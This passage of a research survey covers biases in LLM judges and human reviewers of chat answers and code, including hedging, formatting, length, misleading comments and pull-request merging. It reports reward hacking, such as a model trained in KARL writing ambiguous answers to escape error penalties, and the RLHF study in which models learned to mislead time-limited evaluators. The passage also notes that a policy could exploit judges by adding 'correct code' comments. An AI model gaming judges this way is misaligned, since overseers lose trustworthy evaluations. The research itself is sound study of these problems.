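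Even this modest link between hedging and error may not help a rater who compares two answers to the same question. The link may arise because models hedge more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. The difficulty is the same for both answers, so the hedged one may be no more likely to be wrong.

A model's choice of hedging phrase seems to add little information about its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it, then averaged these estimates for each phrase. When they used the averages to predict GPT-5's confidence in new statements, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 within the same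 set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. For most of the models with published figures, the ranking of phrases was also much less consistent once they excluded unhedged statements. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, likewise found only a weak link between how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded and its internal certainty.

Poorly placed hedges can make people doubt correct work. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an AI partner that added hedges based on its own uncertainty. The partner hedged on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance dropped by 15.8 points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18.4 points on all correct turns, though neither drop was statistically significant.

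If the verdict is about how useful an answer is, its confidence should count even when the rater has a key. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the claim was true, 0 if not). Suppose readers take a plain answer to mean 90% certainty and a hedged one to mean 60%. These are the penalties:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
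|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Hedged | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.33 if it answers plainly and 0.24 if it hedges. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figures are 0.09 and 0.18, so hedging increases its penalty. A rater can therefore legitimately mark down a hedge on a correct answer, as long as they mark down a confident wrong answer much more. A rater who can't recognise wrong answers will tend to score every answer as if it were correct, which always favours the plain answer.

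Rewarding hedges regardless of correctness causes the opposite problem. A model that hedges everything to protect its score gives readers no way to tell which of its claims are doubtful. *KARL* (2026) describes training a model with an LLM judge that sorted its answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining. The model learned to write ambiguous answers, which the judge counted as correct if they included the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so it avoided the penalty for errors. The fix was to count answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" as abstentions first and have the judge grade only the rest. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, guards against a similar trick by allowing one to three hedges in a typical caption and cutting the reward for each extra one.

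## Language models as judges of chat answers

In *Style Over Substance*, an early study that first circulated in 2023, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of several qualities instead of one overall verdict. This significantly improved the LLM judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

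The finding doesn't show that judges reward length for its own sake. An answer that is too short leaves something out, and a rater could reasonably consider that worse than a small factual error.

### Changing one property at a time

Later tests measure reliance by changing one property of one answer in a pair and counting how many verdicts change. Some of these changes are noise, because a language model may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove this noise by sending each unchanged prompt twice and subtracting:

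$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the property} - \text{share changed by a plain repeat}$$

If a fake citation changes 12 of 100 verdicts and rerunning the judge on unchanged input changes 4, the excess is 8 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased on a test only if the excess is clearly above 5 percentage points.

A test's result also depends on which answer it changes. Padding only the worse answers can expose a judge that rewards padding, because the padding can lead it to pick the worse answer. A judge that punishes padding will look unbiased on the same test, or even unusually accurate, because its bias causes mistakes only when the better answer is padded.

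Researchers have tested many properties in this way. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, sort twelve of them into four groups:

| Group | What changes |
|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone, specific-looking details |
| Context | A claim that most people prefer one answer, or a remark such as "wait, let me think" between the answers |
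| Presentation | The order of the answers |
| Diversity | Hints about the gender or race of a person |

Only the first group consists mainly of surface features of the answer itself. The researchers also separate bias from plain error, since a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may simply have missed the mistake, without being influenced by any surface feature. They do this by looking only at pairs that the judge got right before the change.

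### Formatting and length in five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. One set paired Markdown with plain prose, and another paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other. If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose the formatted version 88% of the time.

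Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five models, on 2,391 pairs of unaltered MT-Bench answers. They calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose (Soumik) | Longer over shorter (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
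|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Soumik concludes that formatting is the dominant bias and that the effect of length differs between models. Three judges clearly chose the longer version more often. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is less certain, since it means that, out of 50 pairs, the model chose the shorter version in only six more pairs than the longer one. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when length added something.

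This is compatible with the correlations in the last column, although they seem to contradict it. Even a tiny preference can produce a high score on pairs with the same content, as with the reward models that nearly always chose bold text. In MT-Bench, the answers also differ in quality, which can easily outweigh such a preference.

The correlations are still surprisingly low. If the better answers in MT-Bench are even slightly longer on average, a judge that ignores length should show a positive correlation. None of the 21 judges had a correlation above 0.0103, which is less than the chance error of about 0.02 typical for this many pairs. Something in the calculation may have cancelled part of the effect, so the low correlations are weak evidence that length no longer matters.

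Whether a preference for Markdown is a mistake depends on how much Markdown helps readers. Two people who judged 30 of Soumik's pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik considers these results proof of bias, but the human comparison rests on only two people. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did.

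Soumik also compared eight corrections with an uncorrected prompt, using human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs as the standard. In the most successful correction, the judge is prompted to score five criteria and reason step by step, then prompted again with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie. With this method, agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance.

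Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties, because people often declared ties on MT-Bench too, and Soumik counts a matching tie as agreement. A judge can also agree with people more often without relying less on formatting.

### Stronger judges and larger panels

Stronger judges seem to be less biased in some respects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four releases of MiniMax's M2 on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed 11.7–14.7%. The effect of adding a fixed string of harmless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

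Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of position flips correlated at −0.96. Using a newer or larger model didn't reliably improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested 18 steps from one model to the next, and only two gave a statistically robust gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest.

Lukassen and colleagues' results also suggest that newer judges have improved on some biases but not others. They compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the older judges but at most 6 in the newer ones. Emotional tone and invented citations influenced the newer judges as much as the older ones. Judges' bias towards their own answers may also persist as they become more capable. Tech Times'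 *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable judges showed no less of this bias.

Switching to cheaper judges can bring back old biases. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found that they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, but all eight they tested had a position bias. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. That drop may overstate the bias. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage that an emotional rewrite can remove.

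A surface feature can also shift these models' probabilities without changing their verdicts. In four of the tests, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. An audit that counts only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a policy trained to raise the probability could still exploit them.

Developers often try to reduce errors by polling several judges. This helps little if the judges make the same mistakes, like the three raters in the earlier example who all tended to favour the longer answer. Yang and colleagues polled the same model several times and measured how much its errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means all the votes are right or wrong together. The figure was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax on LLMBar.

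If five judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.7, Yang and colleagues' formula gives about 81%, so the four extra judges add less than one percentage point. On LLMBar, the formula's median error for their actual panels was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when assuming independence.

The example they emphasise is less suitable because the judge, the smallest Qwen3 model, was wrong more often than right. One, three and five votes gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, but five votes with independent errors would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

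Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This could reduce the influence of near-duplicate judges, but two judges may also agree because both are right, and distinguishing this from shared error requires some answers whose correctness is known.

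### What the judge's explanation leaves out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether LLM judges' explanations reveal what influenced their verdicts. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and briefly explaining why. They then attached labels stating either the year each text was written (2025 or 1950) or who had written it.

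On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. It chose the same answers 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 58% to 42%. On the stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini, or only four stories out of 100. Authorship labels also had an effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped.

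The labels may have changed more verdicts than these net figures show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

Preferring a newer answer or an expert's answer can be reasonable, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. But if a judge used the label for this reason, the reason could have been given in the explanation. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the judges had compared the texts on their merits.

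This makes a written rationale weak evidence of what determined a verdict. The same model writes both, and it can usually find something to praise in whichever answer it has chosen. In this experiment, the prompt also listed the verdict before the reason. Asking for reasoning first may improve the verdict, as Soumik found with Claude Sonnet 4, but the explanation can still be incomplete. Changing the feature and asking again tests more directly whether it affected the verdict.

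### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three parts: checking that a judge scores the same output consistently, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using several judges instead of one.

A good judge must be consistent, but consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are correct, since a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of at least 0.95. Yet in pairs shown in both orders, the answer in one position won about 62.5% of the time.

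For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for lenient judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90 of 100 items are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% agrees with the experts on 89% of items, but its kappa is only 0.25. A judge that accepted everything would agree on 90% and have a kappa of 0.

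Google suggests using several judges and having each one score a single quality, such as accuracy or tone, so that good formatting doesn't raise the accuracy score. Wu and Aji's early results support this. Google also suggests comparing at least two models, but this is less reassuring because the models share errors.

As Lagonsin describes them, none of the three steps tests whether changing a surface feature changes the verdict. A judge could pass all three and still rely on length, particularly if the human experts do too.

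### Whether judges still prefer longer answers

The newest judges often penalise extra length. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, padding the better answer biased all five models from 2026 towards the worse one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. The prompt had told every judge to ignore length. Penalising padding may be partly correct here, since the better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear.

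This evidence deserves more weight than the older results when someone is choosing a judge today. All five of Soumik's judges now have successors, as do GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the newest models in Norman and colleagues' study. But many organisations will keep using old or small judges because they are cheap, and the preference for length is well documented in some of those judges.

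Whether judges favor longer or shorter answers may also depend on the task. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), a company's analysis of its own benchmark, reports that in document analysis the answers its judges picked averaged 6,422 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 3,405. In language detection, the picked answers averaged 58 tokens and the rejected ones 268. These comparisons don't control for answer quality, and naming a language shouldn't take 268 tokens, so the judges may have picked the better answers in both tasks.

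Language models therefore no longer prefer longer answers as a general rule when they act as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and several models from 2024 and 2025 did, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did not in Soumik's test, and the 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' test preferred shorter answers when the extra text was padding. A developer who subtracts points for length to correct for the old preference could make such a judge worse, because it would then penalise long answers twice.

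## Code review by people and models

Verdicts on code are easier to check than ratings of chat answers, because someone can run the code. Developers still use LLM judges when they have no tests, or when running every candidate program would take too long. Human verdicts on code are also plentiful, since public software projects record which changes they accept and reject.

### Names and comments that leave a program's behaviour alone

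*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models rely on a program's appearance when judging its correctness. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 problems from beginners' contests, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each, and removed the original comments. They then changed how the programs looked, but not what they did, in six ways, such as replacing variable names with 24 random letters or adding a function that the program never uses. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 judged whether each program was correct. The table shows how often two of the models accepted Python programs.

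| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | GPT-4o: average accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B: correct accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 73.9% | 49.0% | 16.5% | 66.3% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 41.9% | 70.7% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 72.7% | 46.2% | 16.5% | 64.9% |
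| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 71.4% | 50.0% | 18.1% | 66.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 72.5% | 44.4% | 17.2% | 63.6% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 75.3% | 49.5% | 15.1% | 67.2% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 71.5% | 24.5% | 7.0% | 58.8% |

Average accuracy is the mean of a judge's accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on wrong ones. It depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates:

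$$\text{average accuracy} = 50\% + \frac{\text{correct accepted} - \text{wrong accepted}}{2}$$

If a comment makes a judge accept 10 percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect programs, the judge's average accuracy across the two groups stays the same. The comment has made the judge more willing to accept code, but no better or worse at telling correct code from incorrect code.

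GPT-4o's results mostly follow this pattern. Its acceptance of correct programs ranged from 60.5% to 92.2%, while its average accuracy stayed between 71.4% and 75.3%. With 200 programs of each kind, chance could explain most of that variation in accuracy. Llama's average accuracy fell by 7.5 points when a comment misdescribed the task. Part of that fall may also have occurred because Llama became less ready to accept programs, since a judge that rejects nearly everything scores close to 50% however well it understands code.

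The cue can do harm even when the average stays stable. A comment with the words "correct code" more than doubled the share of wrong programs that Llama accepted. It also raised Llama's acceptance of correct programs, so a policy trained on Llama's verdicts could raise its score by adding the comment to everything it writes.

Random variable names made the judges more lenient in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues tested, with an average shift of 4.3 points. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge stricter, but longer names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, meaningless names may make mistakes harder to find, and the judge may accept a program when it finds none.

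Adding one unused function to the programs had no consistent effect across the judges. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 53.4% for wrong ones. This resembles the preference for length in older models that judged chat answers.

The comments that misdescribed the task are less clearly a surface feature. A comment that contradicts the code is itself a fault, and a human reviewer would probably object to it. But the judges had to decide only whether the program solved the problem, which the comments did not affect.

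Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases, without running them, before giving its verdict. The cues then shifted its verdicts less, particularly on wrong programs, but its average accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### Who wrote the code and what an earlier check said

Judges of real software also see information from outside the code, such as the author's name or the result of an earlier check. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested whether this affects how well language models find security flaws. They gave eight models 435 functions with a known vulnerability and the 435 repaired versions. The code stayed the same, but the prompt came in a reassuring and an alarming form:

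| Cue | Reassuring form | Alarming form |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Principal security engineer | Newly hired junior developer |
| Stakes | False alarms cause delays | Missed flaws cause serious damage |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more code five of the models flagged with the alarming form. The number before the slash is for vulnerable functions and the number after it is for repaired ones.

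| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 / +16.1 | +19.8 / +23.1 | +25.4 / +20.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

In most cells the two numbers are close, so the alarming form led the models to flag more repaired functions as well as more vulnerable ones. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues change how willing a model is to flag code but do not make it better at detecting vulnerabilities. Models also often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

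In the test of stakes, the reassuring form lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by an average of 25.4 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the alarming form hardly changed it. The alarming form may add little because a model looking for vulnerabilities already treats a missed flaw as serious. When the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked code as vulnerable, most models flagged more of it, but GPT-5.2 flagged less.

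The author test is weak evidence that ability didn't change, because the models had little ability to detect vulnerabilities in the first place. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so random flags would be right about 50% of the time, and the models' flags were right 49–55% of the time. Moon and colleagues' results are better evidence because GPT-4o could tell correct programs from wrong ones reasonably well and kept most of that ability under every cue.

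A false claim about a specific line of code can affect more than readiness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others contained false claims that a vulnerable function had a safety check or that a repaired function lacked one. One false assurance was that line 12 checked an index, although it only returned an error value.

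The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. When notes falsely reported a missing check, its accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

When Liu and Gao repeated the test with seven other models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. If the notes had changed only a model's readiness to flag code, the two should have been about equally persuasive. The size of the difference is uncertain, because an alarm can add few flags when a model already flags nearly every function. But the direction makes sense, since accepting an assurance that a check exists removes the reason to look for it.

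Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When deepseek-chat verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed, it recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance. Adding reassuring context is also an obvious tactic for anyone who wants to get bad code approved.

### Choosing between two pieces of code

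When a judge compares two programs, a cue can push it towards one of them but can't make it more willing to accept both. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, put such cues in the judge's instructions and left the programs unchanged. Several cues shifted verdicts towards the program that the instructions favoured, which raised accuracy when that program was correct and lowered it when it wasn't. Distracting text caused the largest change for a GPT-based judge, cutting its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. One general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

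These tests all have an answer key. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the choices of 13 judges with those developers made while working. The developers had chosen between two automatic completions, two edits they had requested, or two chatbot answers about code. The table shows how often the best judge in each setting agreed with the developers, counting only pairs in which the judge made the same choice whichever option came first. The last column shows how often a majority of other people agreed with the developer on a sample of 30 pairs.

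| Setting | Best judge | Agreement with the developer | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Mittal and colleagues emphasise that the best judges were only 6–18 points above chance. This is less concerning given that other people also disagreed with the developer fairly often, though samples of 30 are small. The judges' sensitivity to order is more worrying. Atla Selene 1's agreement in chat falls from 67.4% to 24.4% when verdicts that change with the order count as errors.

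To see what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities such as clarity and error handling. A language model recorded which option in each pair had more of each quality, and the researchers fitted separate formulas to the developers' and the judges' choices. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers favoured shorter ones. The chat data came from Chatbot Arena, whose voters tend to favour longer answers overall, so people's preference for length seems to depend on what they are asking for.

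A judge can disagree with developers without being at fault. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. That is the better priority for judging correctness, though a developer who wants readable code may dislike it. Developers also may not have tested either option before choosing, so their choices can't establish which one was correct.

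### Experiments with human reviewers

Human reviewers also accept more bad code under some conditions. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. The code was either simple or complex, the suggestion was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and some suggestions were wrong.

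Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. Whether the label named a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect. Complexity is a surface feature, but unlike a reassuring comment, it also makes mistakes harder to find. Reviewers may have been less able to spot errors in complex code, or more willing to accept any suggestion. If they also accepted correct suggestions more often in complex code, that would point to greater willingness.

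An older experiment did find that labeling the author of a code change affected how people reviewed it. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 computer science students 60 real code changes and varied whether the supposed author was a man, a woman or a machine. The students were less likely to accept the same changes when they were labeled as machine-written. They were more likely to accept changes attributed to a woman, and spent less time on them.

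The two results don't necessarily conflict. The students in Huang's study had 25 seconds for each change and were lying in a brain scanner, so the label may have influenced them more than it would in ordinary work. They also took part before AI-written code was common, and developers may trust it more now. The newer experiment is larger and found no clear effect, but there could still be a small one.

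### Predicting which changes get merged

Outside the laboratory, pull requests are the largest source of human judgments on code. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared software project, usually with a title and a written description. Someone with permission either merges it into the project or closes it without merging.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, predicted merging from information available when the author opens a pull request. They used AIDev, a large collection of pull requests by people and AI coding agents. Their best model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), reached an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted merges that really happened, with recall, the share of real merges that the model predicted:

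$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The random forest's F1 score of 0.958 is barely higher than the score from predicting "merged" for every pull request. Project maintainers merged 91.8% of the pull requests in this dataset, so that rule has a precision of 0.918, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.957. The random forest's accuracy was 92.0%, only 0.2 percentage points better than the rule's, and it identified roughly one in twenty of the rejected pull requests.

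The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative than the F1 score because guessing "merged" every time gives an AUC of only 0.5. The random forest scored 0.676, so the features contain some information, but much less than the F1 score suggests. With equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, its AUC fell to 0.609.

The lengths of the description and title were among the features the random forest relied on most, ahead of most measures of the size of the change. Pansuriya and colleagues measured the text's length and simple structure, such as whether it contained links or code blocks. They interpret the result as a sign that "textual clarity" matters, but a long description can be unclear. A simple rule based on description length and the number of changed files had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing.

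In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) analysed the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, using data up to 2019. Each request had been reviewed by someone other than its author. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience, they found that most of the elements recommended for descriptions had little or no link with whether a request was merged. Stating the purpose of the change, for example, went with 1% higher odds of merging, a difference that could be due to chance.

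Two elements did better. Explaining the code raised the odds of merging by 12–21%, and saying what kind of feedback the author wanted raised them by 64–72%. The change in probability is smaller than the change in odds. In a project that merges 80% of pull requests, 72% higher odds would mean merging about 87%.

Even these links don't show that reviewers judged the code by its description. An explanation can help a reviewer understand a good change, and a request for specific feedback can start a discussion that improves the code. Pull requests that included such a request did have more comments and stayed open longer. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no significant link between description length and merging.

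### Why merging isn't a verdict on correctness

Many pull requests never get an independent verdict. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,214 pull requests from AIDev. Of those that were merged, the submitter did the merging for 57.6% of the human pull requests and 77.5% of the agent ones. Some agents submit work through the account of the person who runs them, so when the submitter merges, that person is approving work they asked for.

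Yoshioka and colleagues predicted merging far better than Pansuriya and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.960 for agents' submissions and 0.878 for people's. But their 64 features included facts known only later, such as whether the submitter also did the merging. Features of the submitter accounted for 76% of the model's explanatory power for agents and 69% for people, while features of the description accounted for less than 1% in both cases.

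In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the attempts they decided on, with acceptance ranging from 30% for Devin to 73% for Codex. Each agent also tends to write descriptions in its own style, so description length could predict merging just because it depends on which agent did the work. Qi and colleagues therefore compared merged and rejected attempts by the same agent in the same repository (a project's store of code).

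In these comparisons, no difference was detected in the descriptions, including their length and use of template headings. Acceptance was more closely related to the repository's history. It rose from 33% to 84% with the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository had merged, and from about a third to 70% with the agent's own record of merged work there. A good record can be reasonable evidence of quality, but a high merge rate may also mean that a project does little checking.

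The code did differ in one measurable way, as deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. The share of deletions is a surface feature, but maintainers may have good reason to prefer a fix that replaces old code over one that adds more code to maintain.

Maintainers also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to correctness. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of the rejections. The stated reason was an error or a loss of performance in only 8%, inactivity in 9%, an unwanted design in 6%, and a newer change that had replaced the fix in 5%. Devin automatically closed many of its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and a dataset records these as rejections even though no person decided to reject them.

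Merging doesn't guarantee that a fix works either. The owner of one audio project merged an agent's 19-line fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store data so that the program wouldn't have to recalculate it, but part of the storage code was missing, so the program kept recalculating it.

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered less than promised, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs the existing tests didn't cover. Among 23 rejected fixes with a reported speed-up, 6 achieved at least half of the claimed improvement (or made the software at least 1.2 times as fast, if the claim gave no number), and 4 achieved a smaller gain. The researchers chose and tested the two groups differently, so the success rates aren't directly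 comparable. But because some merged fixes failed and some rejected ones worked, a model that perfectly predicted which fixes get merged would still misjudge whether some of them work.

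## Training against time-limited human evaluators

Reviewers approve some broken code even when nobody is trying to get it past them. Training a model to win approval could make such mistakes more common. To test this, researchers need people to judge a model's work before and after training, and an answer key that those people can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports such an experiment, with 150 hours of human evaluation. "Mislead" refers to the effect on people and doesn't imply that the models meant to deceive anyone.

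### Two tasks and three stand-ins for human approval

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which option was correct. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

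During training, the researchers used automatic rewards instead of human verdicts. For reading, they trained a task-specific reward model on earlier human judgements of answers and arguments, and a general one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had often checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

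This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Passing two easy tests therefore predicts approval better than correctness does, as a surface feature might. But unlike length, passing these tests is direct evidence that part of the program works.

### More mistakes after training

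The researchers hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had dismissed candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

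| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

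These figures also show whether evaluators had simply become more willing to approve. Accepting a wrong answer adds both an error and an approval, while rejecting a correct answer adds an error and removes an approval. If the share of correct answers stays the same, then

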